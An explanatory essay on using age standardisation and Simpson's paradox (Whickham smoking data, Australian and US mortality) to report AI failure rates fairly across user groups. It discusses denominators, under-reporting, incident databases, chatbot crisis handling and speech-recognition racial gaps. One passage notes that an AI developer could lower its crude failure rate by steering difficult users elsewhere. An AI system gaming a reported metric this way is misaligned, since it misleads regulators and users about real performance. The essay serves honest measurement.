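# Age-standardised comparison as a model for reporting AI failure rates across user groups

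## How adjusting for age can reverse a comparison of death rates

Death rates rise so steeply with age that a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a young country even if its people are healthier at every age. Statisticians correct for this with age standardisation, which means calculating what each population's death rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. Medical researchers make similar adjustments for sex, race and other factors associated with risk. Unadjusted AI failure rates for different user groups can mislead in a similar way, because users bring AI systems different work, some of it much more likely to go wrong.

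### Smoking and survival in Whickham

In 1972–74 researchers surveyed people in Whickham, near Newcastle upon Tyne in north-east England, about thyroid and heart disease and asked whether they smoked. A follow-up study twenty years later established who was still alive. The comparison covers 1,314 women who smoked at the first survey or had never smoked. The Danish teaching text *Er rygning usundt* ("Is smoking unhealthy") reproduces the totals from a 1996 article by David Appleton, Joyce French and Mark Vanderpump. Of the 582 smokers, 139 (24%) had died, compared with 230 (31%) of the 732 women who had never smoked.

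Dividing these women into age bands changes the comparison of death rates, which otherwise suggests that smoking protected them. The counts by age band come from *Whickham data*, an online worked analysis of the same cohort.

| Age at first survey | Smokers who died | Non-smokers who died |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 19 of 288 (6.6%) | 13 of 340 (3.8%) |
| 45–64 | 78 of 245 (31.8%) | 52 of 199 (26.1%) |
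| 65 and over | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 165 of 193 (85.5%) |
| All ages | 139 of 582 (23.9%) | 230 of 732 (31.4%) |

A larger share of smokers than non-smokers died in every age group, though the gap in the oldest group was 0.2 percentage points, too small to be meaningful.

The older women produced the reversal. Only about one in five of those aged 65 or over smoked, compared with half of the younger women. Women born around 1940 were the first British generation in which many smoked substantial numbers of cigarettes throughout their adult lives, and women who had turned 65 by the early 1970s were a generation older. Most of these older women were going to die within twenty years whether they smoked or not. They account for 165 of the 230 deaths among non-smokers but only 42 of the 139 among smokers. Because the non-smokers included many more old women, the difference in overall death rates reflects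 age rather than smoking.

Epidemiologists call each age band here a *stratum*, meaning a slice of the data within which the underlying risk is roughly the same. A group's *case mix* is the way it divides among the strata. Here, 8% of the smokers were 65 or over, compared with 26% of the non-smokers. A group's overall death rate is the average of its stratum rates, weighted by its case mix, so it changes when the case mix changes, even if the rate in each stratum stays the same. Age is a *confounder* in this comparison because it is associated with smoking and separately affects the risk of death, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of smoking.

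*Standardisation* removes the difference in case mix by applying the same mix to both groups. If smokers and non-smokers had each had the age mix of all 1,314 women together, and women of each age and smoking habit had still died at the rates in the table, 29.7% of the smokers and 26.4% of the non-smokers would have died. These figures are hypothetical, but they answer a question much closer to the one people have in mind when they ask whether smokers die sooner.

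The analysis in *Whickham data* uses an odds ratio, which is the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) among smokers divided by the same odds among non-smokers. Ignoring age, the ratio is 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.88, which favours the smokers quite clearly. With age in the model, it is 1.25, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.73. That interval includes 1, so these data alone cannot rule out that smoking made no difference. The reversal is also only partial when the age bands are finer. The full table, described in R Documentation's *Survival and Smoking*, has 14 rows, one for smokers and one for non-smokers in each of seven age bands. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) notes that smokers did better in the second-youngest band. The case against cigarettes rests on other studies, but the Whickham data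 firmly support the narrower point that the smokers' apparent advantage came from their age.

### When a reversal can happen

A reversal of this kind goes by the name of Simpson's paradox, after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, points out that Simpson himself did not think it a paradox, and there is indeed no contradiction in it. Write $D$ for death, $S$ for smoking, $N$ for not smoking and $b$ for a stratum. The paradox is that

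$$P(D \mid S) < P(D \mid N) \quad \text{while} \quad P(D \mid S, b) > P(D \mid N, b) \ \text{ for every } b,$$

or the same with all the inequalities turned round.

Adjusting for age can reverse a comparison only if the groups differ in case mix and the strata differ in risk by more than the groups differ within a stratum. For two strata, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan give the exact condition, which is that both groups' rates in the safer stratum must be lower than both groups' rates in the more dangerous one. The Whickham data have three strata but show the same pattern. The death rates of smokers and non-smokers never differ by more than 6 percentage points within an age band, whereas moving up one band adds at least 22 points.

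Complete reversals are probably uncommon. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan generated ten million random sets of probabilities for three yes-or-no variables and found the paradox in about 4.3% of them. Earlier work that drew the random numbers differently found 1.7% and 2.7%. Real data are not random draws, so these figures can't be used to predict how often reversals occur in any particular field. They also exclude the milder, presumably more frequent cases in which adjustment halves or doubles a gap without changing the ranking.

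### Two national comparisons

Two Australian health surveys of 2004/5 give a reversal that matters for policy. Overall, 12% of Indigenous Australians had a long-term circulatory condition such as heart disease, against 18% of the Australian population as a whole. But in every age band above 24 the Indigenous figure was the higher one:

| Age | Indigenous Australians | All Australians |
|---|---|---|
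| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |

The Indigenous population was much younger, and few young people have heart disease. A health department that relied on the 12% and 18% figures would have got the current caseload per head roughly right but badly misjudged people's health.

American death statistics show the same thing on a larger scale. Deaths in 2023 numbered 2,308,328 among White Americans and 385,399 among Black Americans (both groups here exclude people of Hispanic origin). These counts mostly reflect the size of each group. A *rate* divides the count by the *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for the event to occur, which for national deaths is the population over one year. The *crude rate* is all the deaths in a group divided by all its exposure, with no adjustment. *Trends in Births and Deaths* (Hamilton, Driscoll and Miniño,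 2025) puts the crude death rate for 2023 at 11.8 per 1,000 White Americans and 9.1 per 1,000 Black Americans.

Adjusting for age reverses the comparison for the same year. The crude rates are roughly 910 deaths per 100,000 for Black Americans and 1,180 for White Americans, which makes the Black rate 23% lower. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2025) gives age-adjusted rates of 924.4 and 778.2, which makes the Black rate 19% higher. In the provisional figures for 2025, the adjusted Black rate is 20% higher, at 869.0 compared with 724.2 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

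Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026) write in *Mortality in the United States, 2024* that age-adjusted rates remove the bias that can arise when populations have different age structures. This is the official reason for adjusting, and Whickham illustrates it. But an adjusted rate doesn't describe any actual population. In the 2023 figures, adjustment barely changed the Black rate and cut the White rate by a third, because the standard age distribution applied to everyone is much younger than the White population now is. A different standard would have given different rates. Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025) write in *Deaths* that nobody should ever use age-adjusted rates to rank causes of death, since the ranking would change with the standard. The adjusted rate of 924.4 is informative when compared with 778.2 but not much use by itself, and anyone planning hospital beds or funerals still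 needs the crude rate.

Adjusting for age can reverse a comparison of death rates because the risk of dying varies so much with age. In 2025, according to Ahmad and colleagues, the rate was 14.0 per 100,000 at ages 5 to 14 and 12,787.5 at 85 and over, about nine hundred times as high. This underlying risk is called the *hazard*, the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among those to whom it has not yet happened. A death rate for a narrow age band over a single year approximates a hazard. The Whickham percentages instead give the share of women who died at any time over two decades, and they allow a fair comparison only because the follow-up was equally long for everyone.

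A *baseline hazard* is the hazard a group would have at the reference level of the factor being studied. When the factor is smoking and the reference level is not smoking, the baseline hazard of the older Whickham women is the rate at which they would have died as non-smokers. That rate was very high, so smoking could add little to it over twenty years.

### Why sex and race enter some adjustments and not others

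Age is the usual variable to adjust for, but medical studies often adjust for sex and race too. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (2019) shows why with a constructed example in which 400 men and 400 women have the same disease. Half of the 800 take a new drug and half take a placebo. The drug seems to work, since 200 people (50%) recover on it and 160 (40%) recover on the placebo. But the drug makes recovery less likely for both sexes. Among women, 20% recover on the drug and 30% on the placebo, while among men, 60% recover on the drug and 70% on the placebo.

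The comparison is misleading because three hundred men but only one hundred women received the drug, and in this example men are much more likely to recover anyway. Sex is a confounder here, as age was in Whickham, because it affects recovery and differs between the treated and untreated groups. Race can also be a confounder. If patients of one race are more likely to die from a disease and less likely to get the new treatment, the treated patients will do better even if the treatment is useless. Researchers who compare treatments, or exposures such as smoking, therefore compare groups that are as similar as possible in sex and race.

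Adjusting for a factor means comparing the groups among people who are alike in that factor. A comparison between races therefore cannot be adjusted for race, because a group made up only of Black Americans contains no White Americans to compare them with. This is why the American death rates for Black and White people are adjusted for age but not for race. Whether to adjust for a variable thus depends on the question, and a table of counts cannot settle it. Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) discusses the view that resolving the paradox requires causal considerations, about what influences what, and that statistical ones are not enough. In Whickham the causal question is easy, since smoking does not affect a person's age.

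### From deaths to AI failures

The parts of a survival comparison have fairly natural counterparts in AI.

| In survival statistics | In AI failure reporting |
|---|---|
| Death | A failure or incident: a crash, a harmful answer, a missed diagnosis |
| Time at risk, such as a year of life | Exposure: miles driven, conversations held, months of use |
| Age | Whatever makes failure likelier for users of any group, such as road type or the difficulty of a request |
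| Smokers and non-smokers, or Black and White Americans | The user groups that the report compares |

In an invented example, a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations with speakers of a majority language and 10,000 with speakers of a minority language. The majority speakers bring equal numbers of easy and hard requests, and the chatbot fails on 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The minority speakers bring 9,000 easy requests and 1,000 hard ones, and it fails on 2% and 15% of them respectively. The crude failure rates are 5.5% for the majority and 3.3% for the minority. A regulator who saw only these rates would conclude that the chatbot serves the minority better, although it fails them more often on both kinds of request. The minority's crude rate is lower because more of their requests are easy, just as a younger population lowered the crude death rate in the Australian example.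 If both groups brought equal numbers of easy and hard requests, the rates would be 5.5% for the majority and 8.5% for the minority.

Companies could also exploit the crude rate. Charpentier describes how a hospital can improve its ranking by admitting less serious cases. In his fictional example, one hospital has a lower death rate than another among both healthier and sicker patients, but a higher rate overall, 50% against 40%, because it treats most of the sicker patients. An AI developer that steered difficult users elsewhere would lower its crude failure rate in the same way.

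The proposal is to report AI failures the way health statisticians report deaths. Where user groups differ in baseline risk, reports would include both crude rates and rates adjusted to a common case mix. Hardly anyone has written about AI failures in these terms, so the evidence has to come from epidemiology, studies of how models perform for different subgroups, and automated driving, where adjusted failure rates are already in public use.

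Death rates are an imperfect model for AI failure rates because a death happens once and is recorded, whereas a chatbot can fail the same person every day without anybody recording it. Age is also unusually safe to adjust for, because hospitals don't affect how old their patients are. An AI system, however, can make a request hard by handling the user's language badly, and adjusting for language would then hide a fault that the report should reveal.

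The terms "base rate" and "baseline hazard" are easy to confuse. A *base rate* is the prevalence of a condition in a group. The Australian figures of 12% and 18% are base rates, since they are shares of people who have a condition, with no unit of time. A *baseline hazard* is how often events happen, per month or per thousand miles. For an AI tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs, the base rate is the share of a group's photographs that show cancer. If the question is whether a new version of the tool fails more often, the baseline hazard is the old version's failure rate for people in that group, per month of use. A group can have a high base rate and a low baseline hazard, or the reverse. The base rate also affects some measures of error, such as the share of the tool's alarms that are false, even when the tool is equally good at spotting cancer and at clearing healthy skin in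 every group.

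## Count the failures and the chances to fail

Governments register deaths and count populations, so epidemiologists usually start with both the numerator and the denominator of a death rate. No such ready-made records exist for AI failures, so anyone comparing failure rates across user groups must first decide which events count as failures, what counts as a chance to fail, and how long to keep counting.

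### Defining the failure

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and calls an incident that caused no harm a near miss. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to someone who ignores the advice has produced a near miss. A report can reasonably count near misses or leave them out, but the rule has to be the same for every group. If a company learns about adults' failures from complaints and about teenagers' failures by scanning their conversations, it will count many near misses for teenagers and few for adults, and teenagers will appear to get worse service.

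Even specialists disagree about which replies are failures. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. With that much disagreement, raters who were slightly stricter about conversations with teenagers could create a gap between age groups where none exists. The same raters should therefore judge both groups' conversations, preferably without knowing which group each user belongs to.

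*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for writing such choices down. It has slots for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe. The paper's example takes conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts how many per calendar year include a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

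### Choosing the unit of exposure

The denominator of a failure rate is the exposure, and there is often more than one reasonable way to measure it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three for AI in hospitals. The narrowest unit is the model output, meaning any prediction, risk score or warning the software generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds. A broader unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the software recommends something and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter in which any AI system is active, however small its role.

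Santoro points out that each unit gives a different rate for the same harms. The choice can also change which group looks worse off, as in this invented example:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 12 | 9 |
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Harms per million outputs** | 6 | 6 |
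| **Harms per 10,000 decisions** | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Harms per 10,000 encounters** | 12 | 9 |

The failure rate per output is the same for both groups, but the rate per decision is higher for younger patients and the rate per visit is higher for older patients. All of these rates are correct. Older patients face twice as many AI-assisted decisions per visit, so their lower risk per decision adds up to a higher risk per visit.

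Santoro argues that each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible. The rate per output describes the software alone, whereas the rate per decision describes the software and the clinician together. The rate per encounter is the one that matters to a patient on the way to hospital. It is also the easiest to estimate, because most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Better logging could identify those decisions, but Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate per decision couldn't show that AI caused the harms. Showing that would require a comparison with care provided without AI.

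Chatbot failures can be counted per message, per conversation or per user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. OpenAI has noted elsewhere that such signs can be subtle and spread across many messages, so messages are a poor unit for judging how a chatbot handles a crisis. Conversations seem better for that, and users are better for judging how many people the chatbot fails.

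The period matters as much as the unit. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but 7.8% if different people did so each week and the user base stayed the same. A weekly share for one group therefore can't be compared with a yearly share for another. The count also has to allow for users who leave partway through, because their records can't show any later failures, a problem statisticians call censoring.

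### Why adjustment cannot repair a bad denominator

Standardisation corrects for differences in case mix, but it takes the failure rate in each stratum as given. Suppose that a company records a fraction $p$ of a group's failures and overstates the group's exposure by a factor $c$, and that both are the same in every stratum. Every stratum rate for that group is then wrong by a factor of $p/c$, and so is any weighted average of them. For two groups, A and B,

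$$\frac{\text{recorded rate for A}}{\text{recorded rate for B}} = \frac{\text{true rate for A}}{\text{true rate for B}} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B} \times \frac{c_B}{c_A}.$$

The weights do not affect the last two factors, so no choice of standard population can remove the error.

A company might divide failures by registered accounts because it already has that number. If half of teenagers' accounts are active but only a quarter of adults' are, the teenage failure rate will be twice as high even when active users of both ages experience failures equally often. Adjusting for the difficulty of users' requests would leave the ratio at 2.

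Adjustment helps when the error depends on the stratum, not the group. If English speakers of all ages report 60% of their failures and everyone else reports 30%, comparing teenagers with adults who speak the same language removes the distortion. But this requires knowing what causes the error and having recorded that cause.

### What incident databases count

The best-known public records of AI failures contain no denominators. Volunteers submit news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them into incidents. The OECD's monitor collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to classify them. In spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to incidents.

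According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. It could also reflect wider use of AI, better detection or more dangerous systems, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

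An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, keeps a record and tells someone who will publicise it. The database's editors must then find the story and judge it to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers are the most likely to be included. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

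The counts also depend on how many harms a single entry covers. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described large numbers of users or chatbots.

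Reporting can be more complete than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the American aviation authority's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and some add detail to collisions already on file. The AI databases have no comparable estimate of how much they miss, either overall or for each user group.

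### How unequal reporting imitates a disparity

In another invented example, an AI system holds 100,000 conversations with each of two groups and fails each group 100 times. Group A reports 60% of its failures and group B reports 30%. The company's log contains 60 failures for A and 30 for B, so A's recorded rate is twice B's even though the system fails both groups equally often. If the system had failed group B 200 times, the log would contain 60 failures for each group, even though B's true failure rate was twice A's.

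The greater danger in practice is probably that a real disparity disappears from the recorded rates. People who are poor, live far from the media or don't speak English are less likely to get their complaints recorded, and they are often the people a comparison between groups is supposed to protect. A low recorded failure rate for such a group is weak evidence that the system serves it well.

Knowing roughly how often users report failures doesn't help much. If each group reports somewhere between 30% and 60% of its failures, a recorded ratio of 2 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 1 to 4. It is better to review a random sample of conversations from each group, whether or not anyone complained. This gives a failure rate directly and shows what share of failures users report, which can then be used to correct the larger log.

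Random samples work badly for very rare failures because reviewers would have to read an enormous number of conversations. Companies therefore use software to flag likely cases first. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of real crises. Such software could easily miss more cases in one group than in another, for instance because it doesn't recognise teenagers' slang, and this would distort the comparison again in a less obvious way.

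### Separating reporting, use and harm

Two overlapping teams of researchers published methods in 2026 for interpreting incident counts, both borrowed from the study of disease outbreaks. Their shared premise is that a count mixes three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure and total harm in two periods and compare how fast each has grown. They call a problem "escalating" if both exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit of exposure is falling. When exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" if harm per unit of exposure is rising and "receding" if it isn't. If the evidence is too weak for any of these labels, they call the problem unclassifiable.

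A study of chatbots and self-harm multiplied the estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who have risky conversations. This gave about 4 million risky conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The study then applied the rate of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which it put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. This gave about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total failures rose by two-thirds, while failures per risky conversation fell from 60% to 33%. The study classified the problem as mitigating, although a simulation that allowed for uncertainty gave this label a probability of only 58.6%.

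The failure percentages are probably much too high, because OpenAI deliberately filled its tests with conversations likely to go wrong. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Mengesha and colleagues answer this sort of objection by arguing that stable biases cancel out when one period is compared with another.

OpenAI's figures give that argument mixed support. Between two versions of its GPT-5 model, unsatisfactory replies on the self-harm test fell from 23% to 9%. This 61% drop is close to the 65% drop that OpenAI estimates for real conversations. On the psychosis and mania test, unsatisfactory replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but the estimated drop in real conversations was again 65%.

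Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, sort each type of harm into one of six phases, from no known cases to rare and under control. To test whether news-based counts could identify the phase, they used self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report every collision. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database were only weakly correlated with the official ones (0.12). The phases inferred from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but the decline could have been due to chance (p = 0.274). The researchers concluded that experts who know the industry should determine the phase, with the statistics as one input.

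Deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) have no official count and no natural denominator. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. On this measure the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw counts didn't surge until 2023. But a project's popularity reflects interest in the tool, not how many fakes people make with it. Mengesha and colleagues looked at deepfake scams, a narrower category, and judged them unclassifiable, which seems the safer verdict.

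Both frameworks compare time periods, and neither case study compares groups of users. This matters because a bias that stays constant over time may still differ between groups. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that treating users of all ages alike may hide differences, and suggest a separate analysis of teenagers.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that a fair comparison requires groups with comparable exposure and conditions of use, and the same definition and method of recording failures. The company that runs a system usually has the best data on these but also has an interest in the result, so the paper calls for the company to disclose its methods and, where possible, let outsiders repeat the analysis.

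### What the law requires

Reporting laws could supply better counts than the news does, but current laws cover few events. The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues say the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

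California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They would rarely cover a chatbot that mishandled a conversation with a distressed teenager. The events they target are also too rare for a useful comparison between user groups.

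None of these reporting duties, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, includes a measure of exposure or a breakdown by user group. The AI Act comes closest in its separate rules on monitoring products after release, which require providers to collect and analyse relevant data. The rules don't specify how, so a provider could choose whether to calculate failure rates by group. California's rules for testing self-driving cars show that a law can require both numbers needed to calculate a rate, since companies have had to report their annual mileage as well as their collisions.

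Santoro wants regulators of medical AI to go further and require denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. The American rules he reviews require developers and hospitals to disclose information about training data and how they manage bias, but this information doesn't show how often a system fails.

### Separating the user's risk from the system's failure

Good counts and denominators still leave a rate that mixes the user's circumstances with the system's performance. For a chatbot to mishandle a crisis, a user in crisis has to start a conversation and the chatbot has to respond badly. The failure rate per conversation is the product of the two:

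$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{crisis}) \times P(\text{mishandled} \mid \text{crisis})$$

These figures are invented:

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that involve a crisis | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Crises that the chatbot mishandles | 5% | 9% |
| Failures per 10,000 conversations | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Teenagers experience more failures because they are three times as likely to be in crisis, but an adult in crisis is almost twice as likely to get a bad response. A regulator who saw only the bottom row might tell the developer to improve how the chatbot handles teenagers in crisis, though it already handles them better than adults in crisis. If it handled both groups' crises as well as it handles teenagers', the adult failure rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per 10,000.

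The bottom row still matters because parents care about the total risk to their children, and a developer with many vulnerable users has good reason to hold its product to a higher standard. A useful report would include all three rows.

The split can mislead if the chatbot affects who is in crisis. A chatbot that deepens its users' despair will have more crisis conversations, and attributing these to the users' own risk would excuse the harm. The split can also mislead if the company overlooks some crises. If 100 users are in crisis and the company detects 80, of whom the chatbot fails four, the recorded failure rate is 5%. If the chatbot also failed the 20 undetected users, as seems likely, the true rate is 24%.

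### What OpenAI's crisis figures can show

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how common crises are, not how often ChatGPT mishandles them. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, according to Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), a summary of an article in the health publication STAT. The percentages therefore imply about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautions that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the numbers.

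OpenAI appears not to have published newer shares. The STAT article still quoted the old ones in April 2026, although OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had already put weekly users above 900 million. Applying the old share to the new total gives 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning, but this assumes the share stayed the same as the user base grew.

These numbers are good evidence that a chatbot used this widely needs to handle crises well. They don't show that ChatGPT causes crises, or that its users are more troubled than other people. Testing either claim requires a comparison with the general population that takes age into account. An overall share of 0.15% could mean that users of every age are equally at risk, or that the share is 0.3% among a younger quarter of users and 0.1% among the rest. In the second case, the overall share would rise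 whenever more young people signed up, even if nobody's risk had changed.

To find out whether teenagers who use ChatGPT are unusually likely to be in crisis, researchers would need to compare the share of teenage users in crisis with the share of all teenagers in crisis, using the same definition and length of time for both. Surveys often ask about suicidal thoughts over the past year rather than the past week, and people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a survey.

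OpenAI could probably produce the figures for its own users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. The company already publishes some statistics on this group. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that in a given week almost nine in ten of OpenAI's teenage users use ChatGPT to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done.

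In its first report on teenagers' use, in October 2026, OpenAI said that they average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The account mentions no crisis rates. Minutes of use could serve as a denominator, but the number of failures is still missing.

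Outside tests offer some evidence on how ChatGPT handles teenagers in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if the testers are right, their staged crises can't show how often real teenagers are in crisis.

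## Choose which differences between groups to adjust for

Few variables in an AI company's records are as safe to adjust for as age. Users differ in their language, equipment and tasks, and some of these differences cause a system to fail one group more than another.

### Four questions about each variable

A variable matters to the comparison only if it differs between the groups and changes the risk of failure. Data can usually show whether both are true. Deciding whether to adjust for the variable also requires judging whether group membership could have caused the difference and whether the developer is accountable for it.

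Suppose a researcher wants to compare how often speech-to-text software makes mistakes for Black and white Americans. Each variable below could differ between the two sets of recordings and affect the error rate, so the table covers only the questions that require judgement.

| Variable | Could group membership have caused the difference? | Is the developer answerable for it? | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
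| Length of recording | No, the researcher cut the audio | No | Yes |
| Speaker's age | No | Not for the ages in the sample | Yes |
| Microphone quality | Possibly, through income | Partly, since many customers have cheap phones | Publish the rates with and without |
| Dialect | Yes | Yes, if the product is for the general public | No |

Adjusting for age in a comparison by race doesn't excuse software that fails older people, because a separate comparison by age would show that.

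American hospitals have faced similar choices for much longer. An expert panel set out criteria for them in *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014), a report from the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of healthcare quality. A variable should have a plausible and measurable link with the outcome, exist before care begins, be hard to manipulate, and not be part of the care itself. The panel gives the example of hand washing, which helps hospitals prevent infections. Adjusting infection rates for it would make hospitals that neglected it look as good as the rest.

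Some differences between user groups are caused by the AI system's own faults, and adjusting for them would hide those faults. For example, a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding people will have longer conversations with them, so adjusting its failure rate for conversation length would hide some of the misunderstandings. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. When the software used automatic transcripts, it was less accurate for Black tutors, because the transcription software handled their speech worse. Human transcripts showed that the Black tutors' talk was of higher quality than the white tutors', but the automatic transcripts did not show this advantage. Adjusting for transcript errors might make the ratings look equally accurate for both groups, even though the Black tutors would still not get credit for the higher quality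 of their talk.

### Confounders and mediators

Dialect is a *mediator*, a variable through which group membership affects the failure rate, whereas age in Whickham was a confounder. Growing up in a Black American community makes a person more likely to speak African American English, a variety with its own consistent rules of pronunciation and grammar, so software that handles this variety badly will make more mistakes for Black speakers. Adjusting for dialect removes the part of the disparity that arises in this way.

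In an invented example, the software gets 10% of words wrong in mainstream American English and 30% in African American English, whoever is speaking. Black speakers use African American English for 80% of their words and white speakers for 5%. The crude error rates are 26% for Black speakers and 11% for white speakers. Adjusting for dialect makes the two rates equal, which correctly shows that the software does no worse for a Black speaker than for a white speaker of the same dialect. But the software still gets about a quarter of Black users' words wrong, and someone who saw only the adjusted rates would conclude there was nothing to fix.

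The breakdown by dialect still helps an engineer locate the fault, but it can't replace the comparison between Black and white users.

A variable can be a confounder in one study and a mediator in another. If researchers happened to record Black speakers on old tape and white speakers on modern equipment, recording quality is a confounder, and they should adjust for it. If Black customers tend to have cheaper phones because they have lower incomes, recording quality is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides part of what those customers experience.

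### The racial gap in speech recognition

The best-known study of this gap, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), adjusted for some differences but deliberately not for dialect. It tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups' snippets on length and the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets from each group.

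They measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke, so the exposure is words spoken. Averaged over the five systems, the rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system did much worse for Black speakers. Transcripts were useless more often than these averages suggest, with an error rate of at least 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

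Koenecke and colleagues then looked at dialect separately. They took 150 snippets from Black speakers and counted features of African American English per word:

| Interview site | Dialect features per word | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 20% |

The Rochester figure is close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, California. Matching the snippets on dialect as well would probably have removed much of the racial gap, which was the study's main finding.

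However, the study did not match on recording equipment. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) point out in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition Performance* that the Princeville interviews were recorded on analogue tape. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper got 56% of the words wrong in these interviews, compared with 29% in 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town in a professionally recorded documentary. The tape probably explains much of the difference, though people may also speak more formally in a documentary.

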